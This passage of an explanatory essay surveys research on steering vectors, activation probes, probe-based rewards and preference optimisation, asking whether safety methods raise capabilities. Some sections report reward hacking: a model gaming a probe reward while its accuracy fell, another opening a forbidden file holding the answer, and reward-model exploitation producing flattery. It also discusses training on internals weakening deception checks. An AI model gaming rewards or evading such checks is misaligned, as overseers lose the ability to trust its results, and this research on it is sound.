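h′ = h + α(h, c)·V_c

where α, the output of the small network, is never negative. The vector for "Problem Decomposition" is therefore always the same, but the push is stronger at some positions than at others.

One of the paper's example problems is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the right answer, 17. The program steered about 12% of the tokens.

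The categories seem fairly stable. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder for one 7-billion-parameter model five times, on average 93% of the categories matched between any two runs, compared with around 30% for large autoencoders. A person who named that model's 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels agreed with them fully on eight and partly on six.

The study covers nine pairs of models. Four of the thinking models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, and four are DeepSeek's distilled models. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last column shows the share of tokens steered on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

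| Base model | Thinking model | How it learned to reason | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% |
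| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Mixed | 22.7% |

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models while steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. For the distilled models, the paper gives a figure of 11%.

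### What "gap recovered" measures

The measure compares three accuracies:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

In the 2025 preprint of the same study, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% on MATH500, QwQ-32B scored 86.4%, and the hybrid of the two scored 84.4%. The hybrid recovered 21 points of the 23-point gap, or 91%.

A hybrid can recover most of the gap and still improve only slightly if the gap is small. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, another hybrid in the preprint recovered 82% of the gap by raising accuracy from 92.6% to 94.4%, because the thinking model scored only 94.8%. The hybrid built on Llama-3.1-8B recovered only 56% on the same test but gained more than 25 points. The percentage is meaningless when the thinking model does worse than the base model, as it did in the smallest pair on GSM8K.

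The 91% was the preprint's headline figure, and the final version's results are rather different. The preprint had only five pairs, and QwQ-32B was its one example of reinforcement learning. The final version adds the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models and describes QwQ's training as mixed. The final version's 11% appears to be an average over the distilled models and QwQ together, since the four distilled models alone average about 8.5%. That would put QwQ at roughly 20% across the tests, far below its earlier result on MATH500.

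A change in method may explain part of the drop. In the preprint, the hybrid tried each vector at several strengths and kept whichever resulting token the thinking model rated most probable, so the thinking model influenced the choice of words as well as when to steer. The preprint's controls suggest that this token selection mattered, or at least that the category vectors mattered less than the headline result implied. The hybrid still scored 77.8% with randomly chosen categories and 77.2% with random vectors in place of the trained ones, keeping more than half of its 21-point gain in both cases. Both controls kept a general "bias" vector, trained on whole passages of the thinking model's reasoning, and that vector alone brought the score to 76.8%.

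The final version has its own weakness because it prompts the two kinds of model differently. The base models receive only the question and "A:", while the thinking models are also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors. That makes sense for their scientific question, but a well-chosen prompt might have closed some of the gap without the vectors, and we can't tell from the 76% how much.

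Even so, the contrast between 76% and 11% fits the view that reinforcement learning, at least on the scale of these projects, mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation can bring in behaviour from a stronger model. The tests covered only mathematics and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the much longer reinforcement learning behind frontier models could still add new skills.

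### Why the hybrid is not a free gain

The method depends on a finished thinking model at every stage, although the paper's title could suggest that anyone can turn a base model into a reasoner by adding a few vectors. The autoencoder learns its categories from the thinking model's activations, the vectors are trained on its solutions, and the thinking model has to process every token during generation so that the program can detect where the two models disagree.

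A company that wanted to use the hybrid would therefore have to pay for the reasoning training and then run two models of the same size side by side, which takes about twice the computation of running one. The hybrid's answers would still be worse on average than those the thinking model gives alone, so no company would choose to deploy it.

It could affect capabilities indirectly. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, changing billions of weights may be an inefficient way to teach it, and Venhoff and colleagues suggest that more targeted interventions on activations could be enough. Another group had already begun testing a similar approach.

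### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes a way to train steering vectors directly, without a thinking model to imitate. The model attempts each mathematics problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This procedure, loosely modelled on DeepSeek-R1's training, can train either all the model's weights or only one steering vector per layer.

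*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, analyses the vectors. It defines the training signal for each attempt as its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Every vector starts at zero, so the vectors don't change the model's behaviour at first.

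The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics tests.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tokens drawn at random by probability | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, most probable token every time | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One trained vector per layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors came within a point of full training in both models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they contain about 100,000 numbers, while the model has more than seven billion weights. This is a stronger result than the hybrid's because the steered model runs by itself with almost no extra computation.

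The measured gain depends on the baseline. When the trained and untrained models both sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the vectors added almost 29 points in Qwen and 14 in Llama. Always choosing the most probable token raised each untrained model's score by about 10 points. Compared with those higher scores, the trained models, still using sampling, gained 18 points in Qwen and little more than 4 in Llama.

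Sinii and colleagues also identified what some of the vectors do. A vector trained only at Qwen's last layer raised accuracy to 29.4%, and its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the start of the untrained model's answers produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", with a weaker effect. A vector one layer earlier worked partly by making two kinds of text more likely: words for procedures, such as "calculations" where the model might otherwise have written "solution", and the symbols that begin comments in Python code.

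An opening word doesn't explain every result. Vectors at single middle layers brought Qwen to about 40%, and researchers don't yet know how. But the parts they have explained look more like getting a model into the right format than teaching it mathematics.

Some of the vectors work in related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 74%. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the general instruction-following model of the same size worse. The two models must also have the same number of layers and the same activation size, so nobody could add a vector from a small open model to a larger frontier model, and only the training method could carry over.

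That method would save a frontier developer less than the parameter count suggests. In these experiments, each training step still required generating 2,048 solutions with the full model and backpropagating the reward signal through the network to the early vectors. The method mainly saves memory during training and storage space when a developer keeps many variants of one model.

The gain is also hard to credit to safety research. The group presented its work as general machine learning and stated no safety purpose. It did build on activation addition and on evidence that behaviours like backtracking correspond to directions in a model's activations. However, a vector found by training is closer to the 2022 work on controlling text than to the subtraction that Turner and colleagues introduced, and the reinforcement learning came from elsewhere. Someone could have combined trained vectors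 with reinforcement learning without activation addition, though perhaps with less reason to expect it to work.

### Steering for shorter reasoning

Steering can also reduce the computation used for reasoning. In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) observe that models often use as much computation on an easy question as on a hard one. Their method, FR-Ponder, computes a steering vector from the difference between prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking and prompts that ask for a direct answer. The model's weights stay frozen, and a separate controller with fewer than a million parameters uses the current activation to determine whether to add the vector again or stop.

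With z for the activation and k for the number of additions so far, each addition has the form

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + αₖ·u

and αₖ shrinks with every step so that the activation cannot drift too far. Suppose the first addition has strength 1 and each later one is about 61% as strong as the one before. The strengths are then 1, 0.61, 0.37 and so on, and however long the controller continues, the total never exceeds about two and a half times the vector. An easy sum might get no push at all towards deliberation, and a hard proof several.

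Reinforcement learning trains the controller, with a reward that rises with accuracy and falls with the amount of computation. The reward also penalises repetition and favours complete solutions, because a controller rewarded only for using less computation could cut the reasoning off. He and Tang report 30% to 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with accuracy unchanged or better.

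If that held for a frontier model, it would be worth a great deal of money. FR-Ponder is an efficiency project, though, and its connection to safety is again through borrowed methods, since it extracts its vector with techniques from representation engineering and from Rimsky and colleagues. Developers can also shorten reasoning without steering vectors. Budget Guidance, for example, predicts how much thinking remains and adjusts the token probabilities to meet a target length. A developer who wanted shorter answers in 2025 would therefore have had other options even if activation addition had never existed.

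### The test on Gemini

In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included the lead author of the activation-addition paper published an account of trying to make Gemini 1.5 models more truthful with steering vectors. The team hoped this would help safety directly and also improve the feedback models give when helping to train other models. Because factual accuracy also counts as a general capability, success would have been a fairly clear case of spillover.

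Averaging the differences between pairs of answers had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early signs suggested that it did not work as well on Gemini 1.5, so the team trained its vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Adding a vector was meant to make the right answer more likely, and subtracting it to make the wrong answer more likely. The team compared the vectors with two standard methods. One put the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt, and the other fine-tuned the model with a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights. Google updated the models halfway through the project, and the table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions before and after the update.

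| | Original Gemini 1.5 | Updated Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| Low-rank adapter | about 92% | at least 95% |

On the original models, the vector worked far better than examples in the prompt and nearly as well as fine-tuning. A single training step on a single question raised accuracy by about 10 points and changed scores on three other tests by no more than a point. A group inside Google that tried the steered model strongly preferred it to one given written instructions.

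Almost all of these benefits disappeared when the models were updated. The vector worked about as well as before, but the new models learned much more from examples in the prompt, so the vector was no longer the better choice. It no longer improved results on the single question, and the internal group now preferred written instructions. In free-form answers, the vectors made the updated models slightly less truthful. The team ended the project.

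An early improvement on a different test of whether models make up answers turned out to come from a labelling error that had swapped right and wrong. The team also concluded that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was of poor quality, so a vector could have scored well by picking up simple patterns in the questions. When the original models reasoned step by step, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores only slightly and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

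The vector needs no additional tokens, whereas 256 examples make every prompt much longer. But a low-rank adapter doesn't lengthen the prompt either, and it scored higher. A large 2025 benchmark of steering methods also found that prompting and fine-tuning outperformed interventions on activations in open models. More recent steering methods have come close to matching carefully engineered prompts, but that gives a developer little reason to switch.

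The Gemini project tested truthfulness, not the vectors that Sinii's group trained for mathematics, so it doesn't rule out a gain in reasoning. As of December 2026, no developer is known to have disclosed that it steers a frontier model to raise its general performance. This is weak evidence that none does, especially because a fixed steering vector is equivalent to a bias term, an ordinary kind of weight. A company could merge one into a model whose layers have bias terms, and outsiders would have no easy way to recognise it. A better reason to doubt that steering has made much difference at the frontier is that full training did at least slightly better than the vectors on both models that Sinii and colleagues studied, and frontier developers can afford full training.

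## Probes as reward signals and stopping rules

Probes are small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations. Safety researchers wanted them to detect false statements and bad intent. Since 2025, researchers have also used probes to train models to make fewer false claims, and to stop reasoning models once their answers are probably right. Both uses produced measurable gains on open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But a probe that detects something well can still be a bad reward signal, and some safety researchers object to any training on a model's internals.

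### Training a probe

To build a probe for false statements, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs the model on them and records the activation at a chosen layer. The simplest probe is linear. With h for the activation, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

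Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and training produces w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. A statement with the activation (2, 1) scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe rates it as probably false. A statement with the activation (0, 1) scores −1, which gives a probability of about 0.27 that it is false.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

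Probes suit safety work well. A false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, so reading the output may not reveal that it is false. By 2023, researchers had found that a model's activations after it reads a statement are a good predictor of whether the statement is true. Probes may also give earlier warning of bad behaviour. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) finds that signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task, often appear in the activations before they appear in the final output. Running a probe also takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

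### Detecting made-up names and dates

Checking a long answer usually means splitting it into claims and searching the web for evidence on each, which is too slow to do while the model is writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinated entities as the model writes. They were motivated by the harm that false medical or legal information could cause. Two of them did the work in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund.

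They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, because an entity corresponds to particular tokens. They extended an existing set of 2,280 factual questions with about ten times as many new ones, and called the result LongFact++. Open models answered the questions at length, and Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label each entity as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

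The labels cover whole phrases, but the mistake may lie in one small part, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". By the end of training, the probe therefore had to give a high score to only one token in a false phrase, but low scores to every token in a true one.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also trained a low-rank adapter reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which takes more compute because it samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The linear probe also identified wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.86, though it was trained on made-up entities. It had apparently learned a more general sign that the model was wrong, which would be useful to someone trying to improve capabilities.

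Obeso and colleagues did not consider the probes ready for production. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true entities, the best probe caught about 70% of the false ones. In another test, the probe could interrupt Llama-3.3-70B and make it answer "I don't know". This raised the model's accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

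### Features as Rewards

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used the LongFact++ dataset to train a model to hallucinate less. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Google's open-weight Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions from the dataset, keeping 999 of them for testing.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can check a sum almost for free, but checking a claim about history takes a web search. Prasad and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited sample with web search, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate its verdicts. The full procedure has five steps:

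1. **Locate a claim.** As Gemma writes, one probe marks the tokens that make up each checkable claim. Its AUC was 0.88.
2. **Classify it.** Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, with an AUC of 0.94. Claims that score above 0.7 go on to the next step.
3. **Respond.** In a separate context, the model decides whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
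4. **Score the response.** There is one probe for retractions and one for corrections, each with an AUC of 0.88. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response.
5. **Update the model.** Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards. The main run had 360 training steps.

In one example the researchers picked out, the model wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then interrupted itself and corrected the number to seven.

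The reward for each response is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores responses for legibility and relevance. A gibberish response that got 0 for legibility would get no reward, even with a probe score of 0.95. This matters because the probes make mistakes. In the paper's examples, one successful correction scored 0.94 and one failed correction scored 0.003, but another failed one scored 0.79.

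Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model is another safeguard. If the probes read the activations of the model being trained, that model could raise its reward by changing its activations while still writing false statements. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, so the model has to change what it writes to raise its reward.

### What the 58% includes

The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations on the test questions. That figure applies to the whole system, in which the probes run alongside the trained model, the model inserts its corrections into the text, and the reward probes help to choose among 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 points into three parts:

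- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points come from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. For example, the model may avoid building on an error that it has just corrected.
- 13 points come from retracting or correcting individual claims.

Without the probes, the trained model would therefore hallucinate 10% less. Training contributes more than that to the full system because it also made the model better at responding to the probes. The untrained Gemma, with the same detection probes and inserted corrections, had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. The other 27 percentage points of the full system's reduction depended on training and, to a small extent, on choosing among 32 responses.

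The 10% doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes and measured the final hallucination rate, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand to guard against this.

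The cost saving was much larger than the reduction in hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, which gives their figure of roughly 90 times cheaper per rewarded intervention. Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, estimates that the budget for the whole run would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. The probes still needed labels from Gemini, but only once.

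General abilities hardly changed. The table shows scores, in per cent, from the researchers' own tests.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |

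Scores on five other tests, mostly of common sense and elementary science, moved by at most 0.4 points. The largest change was the two-point drop on MMLU. Google reports 83.8% on MATH for the same original model, so the low MATH scores here must be partly due to how the researchers ran the test. The comparison rules out a large loss of ability, but it could miss a small change in mathematical skill.

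### Safety, capability or both

Retracting a claim makes a model more honest about the limits of its knowledge and makes the user less likely to act on something false. Correcting the claim, for example by replacing a wrong date with the right one, also gives the user a better answer, which is what customers pay for. The training aimed for about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. If factual accuracy counts as a general capability, as it did in Google's attempt to steer Gemini, the 10% reduction is a modest case of spillover.

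The model seems to have started using information it already had. The benchmarks show no sign that it learned new facts or became better at reasoning. In a test on the untrained Gemma, the researchers generated 256 responses to each hallucination and compared two ways of choosing among them. Choosing with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than asking Gemma to grade the responses in words, so Gemma's activations contained a better ranking of the responses than its written grades did.

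Prasad and colleagues also describe uses beyond safety. They want to help with alignment, where good training signals are hard to find, but their ideas for later projects include making code and reasoning less wordy without losing performance, which would make models more efficient.

A probe that cheaply replaces an expensive judge is useful for much more than detecting hallucinations. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a frozen probe to estimate whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria, and rewards the model accordingly. Labels for the probe cost about $2.43. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) is closer to pure capability work. It uses a probe to reward a model for writing practice problems at the edge of what another model can learn. High accuracy was not enough, because a probe that gives every new problem almost the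 same score gives the model little to learn from.

### Stopping when the answer is probably right

Reasoning models often find the right answer and then keep checking it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues at New York University tested whether a probe could detect when a model should stop. They studied QwQ-32B and five of the smaller open models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

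They split each chain of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", which tend to mark the start of another attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer at the end of each attempt and labelled it right or wrong, and they trained a probe to predict the label from the model's last-layer activation at that point. Many of the best probes were linear. To use the probe as a stopping rule, they checked its estimate after every attempt and accepted the first answer whose estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold.

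The stopping test used DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the MATH problems. Without the stopping rule, the model got 88.6% right. A threshold of 0.9 kept the same accuracy and cut token use by 19%. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% right. At a similar number of tokens, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of attempts.

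These savings come from cutting off finished chains of thought where the probe would have stopped them. The probe was also trained on problems from the same collection, and it was much less reliable elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K or MATH and applied them to AIME, a harder competition, the estimated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 25 to 28 points on average. A developer who set the threshold on easy problems could stop the model too soon on hard ones, where long reasoning is most useful.

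The study was about how models represent correctness and about efficiency, not about safety. It drew on earlier probes for truth, some of which came from people concerned with AI honesty, so safety research contributed at most part of its background. Developers also had other methods to choose from, as they did with steering for shorter reasoning.

### When a good probe is a bad reward

The stopping rule only reads the model. When a probe supplies the reward, training reinforces any text that the probe scores highly, even by mistake. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) compared the two uses in a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to combine a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and a simple program can check the answer. Their probe distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUC of 0.98.

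Using the probe to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when Yeung and Ramaswamy made the probe's score the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps while true accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a less trained model, every answer eventually had the orderly, step-by-step style that had previously accompanied correct solutions, but the arithmetic was usually wrong.

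Several differences in Goodfire's training may explain why it avoided this. Its reward included separate checks on the text, and it always ran its probes on the original model, whereas the Stanford project regularly replaced its reference copy with the latest version. Goodfire's Gemma model was also 24 times larger. No experiment has tested which of these differences matters most.

In the Stanford project, multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's verdict prevented the collapse. But the result was only 2.8 points better than training with the program alone, and the difference was not significant in the stricter analysis. A probe may therefore add little when a reliable checker is available, and its mistakes are harder to catch without one.

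Other attempts to use a readable signal to improve behaviour have also failed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that features from a sparse autoencoder tracked a robot-control model's progress on its task. Choosing actions that scored highly on those features led to success in one episode out of four, no better than choosing at random, while the unmodified robot succeeded in all four, though this is a tiny sample. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, studied a feature in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguished known from unknown people and things fairly well (AUC 0.81). Steering with it had no effect on whether the model declined to answer. Switching off 200 features together raised incorrect answers about known people and things from 62% to 77%.

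Even a real improvement may have nothing to do with the probe. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning with random rewards can improve reasoning and coding, because the training process itself makes existing abilities easier to use. Anyone who credits a gain to an internal signal should therefore test whether a meaningless signal produces a similar gain.

A later Goodfire study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), made such a comparison. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on a similar number game in which a forbidden file contained the target. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations made no difference. With a penalty based on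 a direction for cheating, the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. On chess puzzles with a similar opportunity to cheat, which it had not trained on, its rate of honest solutions rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%, depending on the version of the method.

This is the clearest case of an internal reward improving both safety and performance. However, part of the improvement at chess may come from practice at using tools on a task where cheating was no longer rewarded. A developer who knew about the forbidden file could also have deleted it instead of using a probe. The method would be more useful against loopholes that nobody had noticed, if the probe could detect them.

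### The dispute over training on internals

In early February 2026, shortly before the hallucination paper came out, Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath. It proposes a much broader use of interpretability in training, to control what a model learns from each example. Suppose the training data contains correct arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on it will get better at arithmetic but also start to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants to divide each update into parts that people can recognise and keep only the arithmetic. Blocking the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, so Goodfire looks for methods that don't work against the training process, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop".

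McGrath expects this to help with alignment. McGrath also promises in the essay that models will learn from written feedback with fewer examples and gain much more from the same computing power. Those would be capability gains, which Goodfire is openly seeking.

In the essay, Goodfire says that it is not trying to build a superintelligence through self-improving AI. It suggests using fast interpretability tools in training and keeping different, slower ones to test the finished model, and it wants extensive tests before anyone uses these methods near a frontier training run. In an online discussion, McGrath added that frontier companies were unlikely to be major customers. But McGrath would not rule out selling to them, partly because a technique might be good for alignment and still bring a small gain in capability.

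Critics objected the same week. In the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability*, Satya Benson called the plan an instance of "the most forbidden technique". The worry is that a tool for reading a model becomes less trustworthy once developers train the model on the tool's readings, so they could lose an independent way to check whether the model is deceptive. Another participant argued that dividing updates into parts would help only if people could identify and understand all the parts, which they can't. A third was more hopeful, and pointed out that human compassion seems to depend on rewards triggered by our own beliefs about other people, yet doesn't wear away as we age.

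Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether measures based on a model's internals are worse than others. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a reliable test yet and does not trust any existing lie detector, so on this view safety would lose less from the experiments than critics fear. Nanda guesses that uses aimed only at capabilities, such as teaching a model to write tidier code, would damage safety tests less than attempts to train away deception.

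The best reply in that discussion is that once developers train on a model's activations, they have nothing deeper to check. If they train only on behaviour, they can still look at the chain of thought and the activations for signs that the model has merely learned to hide something. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different tools, and that one may keep working when another fails.

The evidence so far gives Nanda's position some support. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. Fel and colleagues found that detectors often remained usable after training or could be restored, although some training methods damaged them much more than others. Both studies come from a company with a commercial interest in the answer, and neither trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. They also tested fairly simple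 properties, so they provide little evidence about deception in a frontier model.

Nanda and the critics also disagreed about how soon frontier companies might adopt these methods. Nanda would be very surprised if they did so in the near future, because changing a company's highly optimised training software would be "a massive pain". One participant replied that running a probe on finished text and adding its score to the reward would take "at most a few days". Nanda accepted that this version would be only fairly annoying, but still expected companies to do it only for a significant gain. None of the studies described above reports a frontier developer using a probe in this way. The only important use of model internals that Nanda recognises so far is probes that detect misuse.

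Participants also noted that an ordinary reward model with a linear output layer is very close to a probe, since it computes a score from a language model's final activations. The main difference is that developers usually train the whole reward model, while Goodfire trained only small probes on a frozen model. The similarity makes the engineering objection less convincing. It also means safety research would deserve less credit if frontier companies adopted probes as rewards, because those companies have long known how to train one model on a score computed from another's activations. Safety research would have contributed evidence that small probes, which need little compute, can work as rewards for properties such as factual accuracy.

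## Preference optimisation and reward-model ensembles

A language model trained for long enough against an ordinary reward model learns to give answers that score well without being good. This weakness was well known long before anyone tried probes as rewards. Two lines of work from 2023 and 2024 changed how developers use reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model from the last stage of training, and ensembles combine several reward models so that their errors partly cancel. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, and Google used averaged reward models for Gemma 3, so the uptake is better documented than for steering or probes. But both methods were meant from the start to make models more useful, so it is doubtful whether they count as safety research.

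### Reward minus a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

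The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, but adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With π(y) for the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for its probability under the starting model, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

over the answers the model produces. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Suppose an answer has a reward of 5 and has become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.69. With β = 1 it is 6.9, more than the reward.

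The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward keeps rising throughout training while the quality that people would see rises and then falls. Asking people to judge every stage would be expensive, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already devised a method that uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the data for a smaller reward model. Researchers train against the smaller model and use the gold model to see when real quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

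The problem persists in newer reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. In an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against a tuned judge of this kind reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 with further training. By then, a model trained against an untuned version of the same judge was at 542. When the judges gave only a verdict, the model trained against the tuned judge stayed ahead throughout.

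*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) lists several consequences of a language model exploiting its reward model. The language model's outputs can become badly written or needlessly long, and it may start to flatter its users. The developer also can't trust the reward to pick the best saved version of the model. Ramé and colleagues consider the safety risks most critical, since a model that pursues the wrong goal could do real harm once people rely on it for important decisions. But a company that cared only about its product would also have good reasons to prevent this exploitation.

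### Why DPO needs no separate reward model

The standard pipeline is also awkward to run. A developer has to train a reward model, then repeatedly generate answers and score them during reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same objective by training directly on the pairs. The derivation has four steps:

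1. For any reward r, there is an exact formula for the model that maximises reward minus penalty. It is π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so answers with higher rewards become more likely. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer.
2. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.
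4. What remains is the probability of each human choice in terms of π and π₀ alone. Training can therefore adjust the language model itself until the choices people made become likely.

With A for the preferred answer and B for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β·log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β·log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

The language model thus also serves as its own reward model. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training.

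The following example uses invented probabilities. Real answers are much less probable because they contain many tokens, but only the ratios matter.

| | Preferred answer A | Rejected answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the starting model | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability after some training | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ratio | 2 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.69 | −0.69 |

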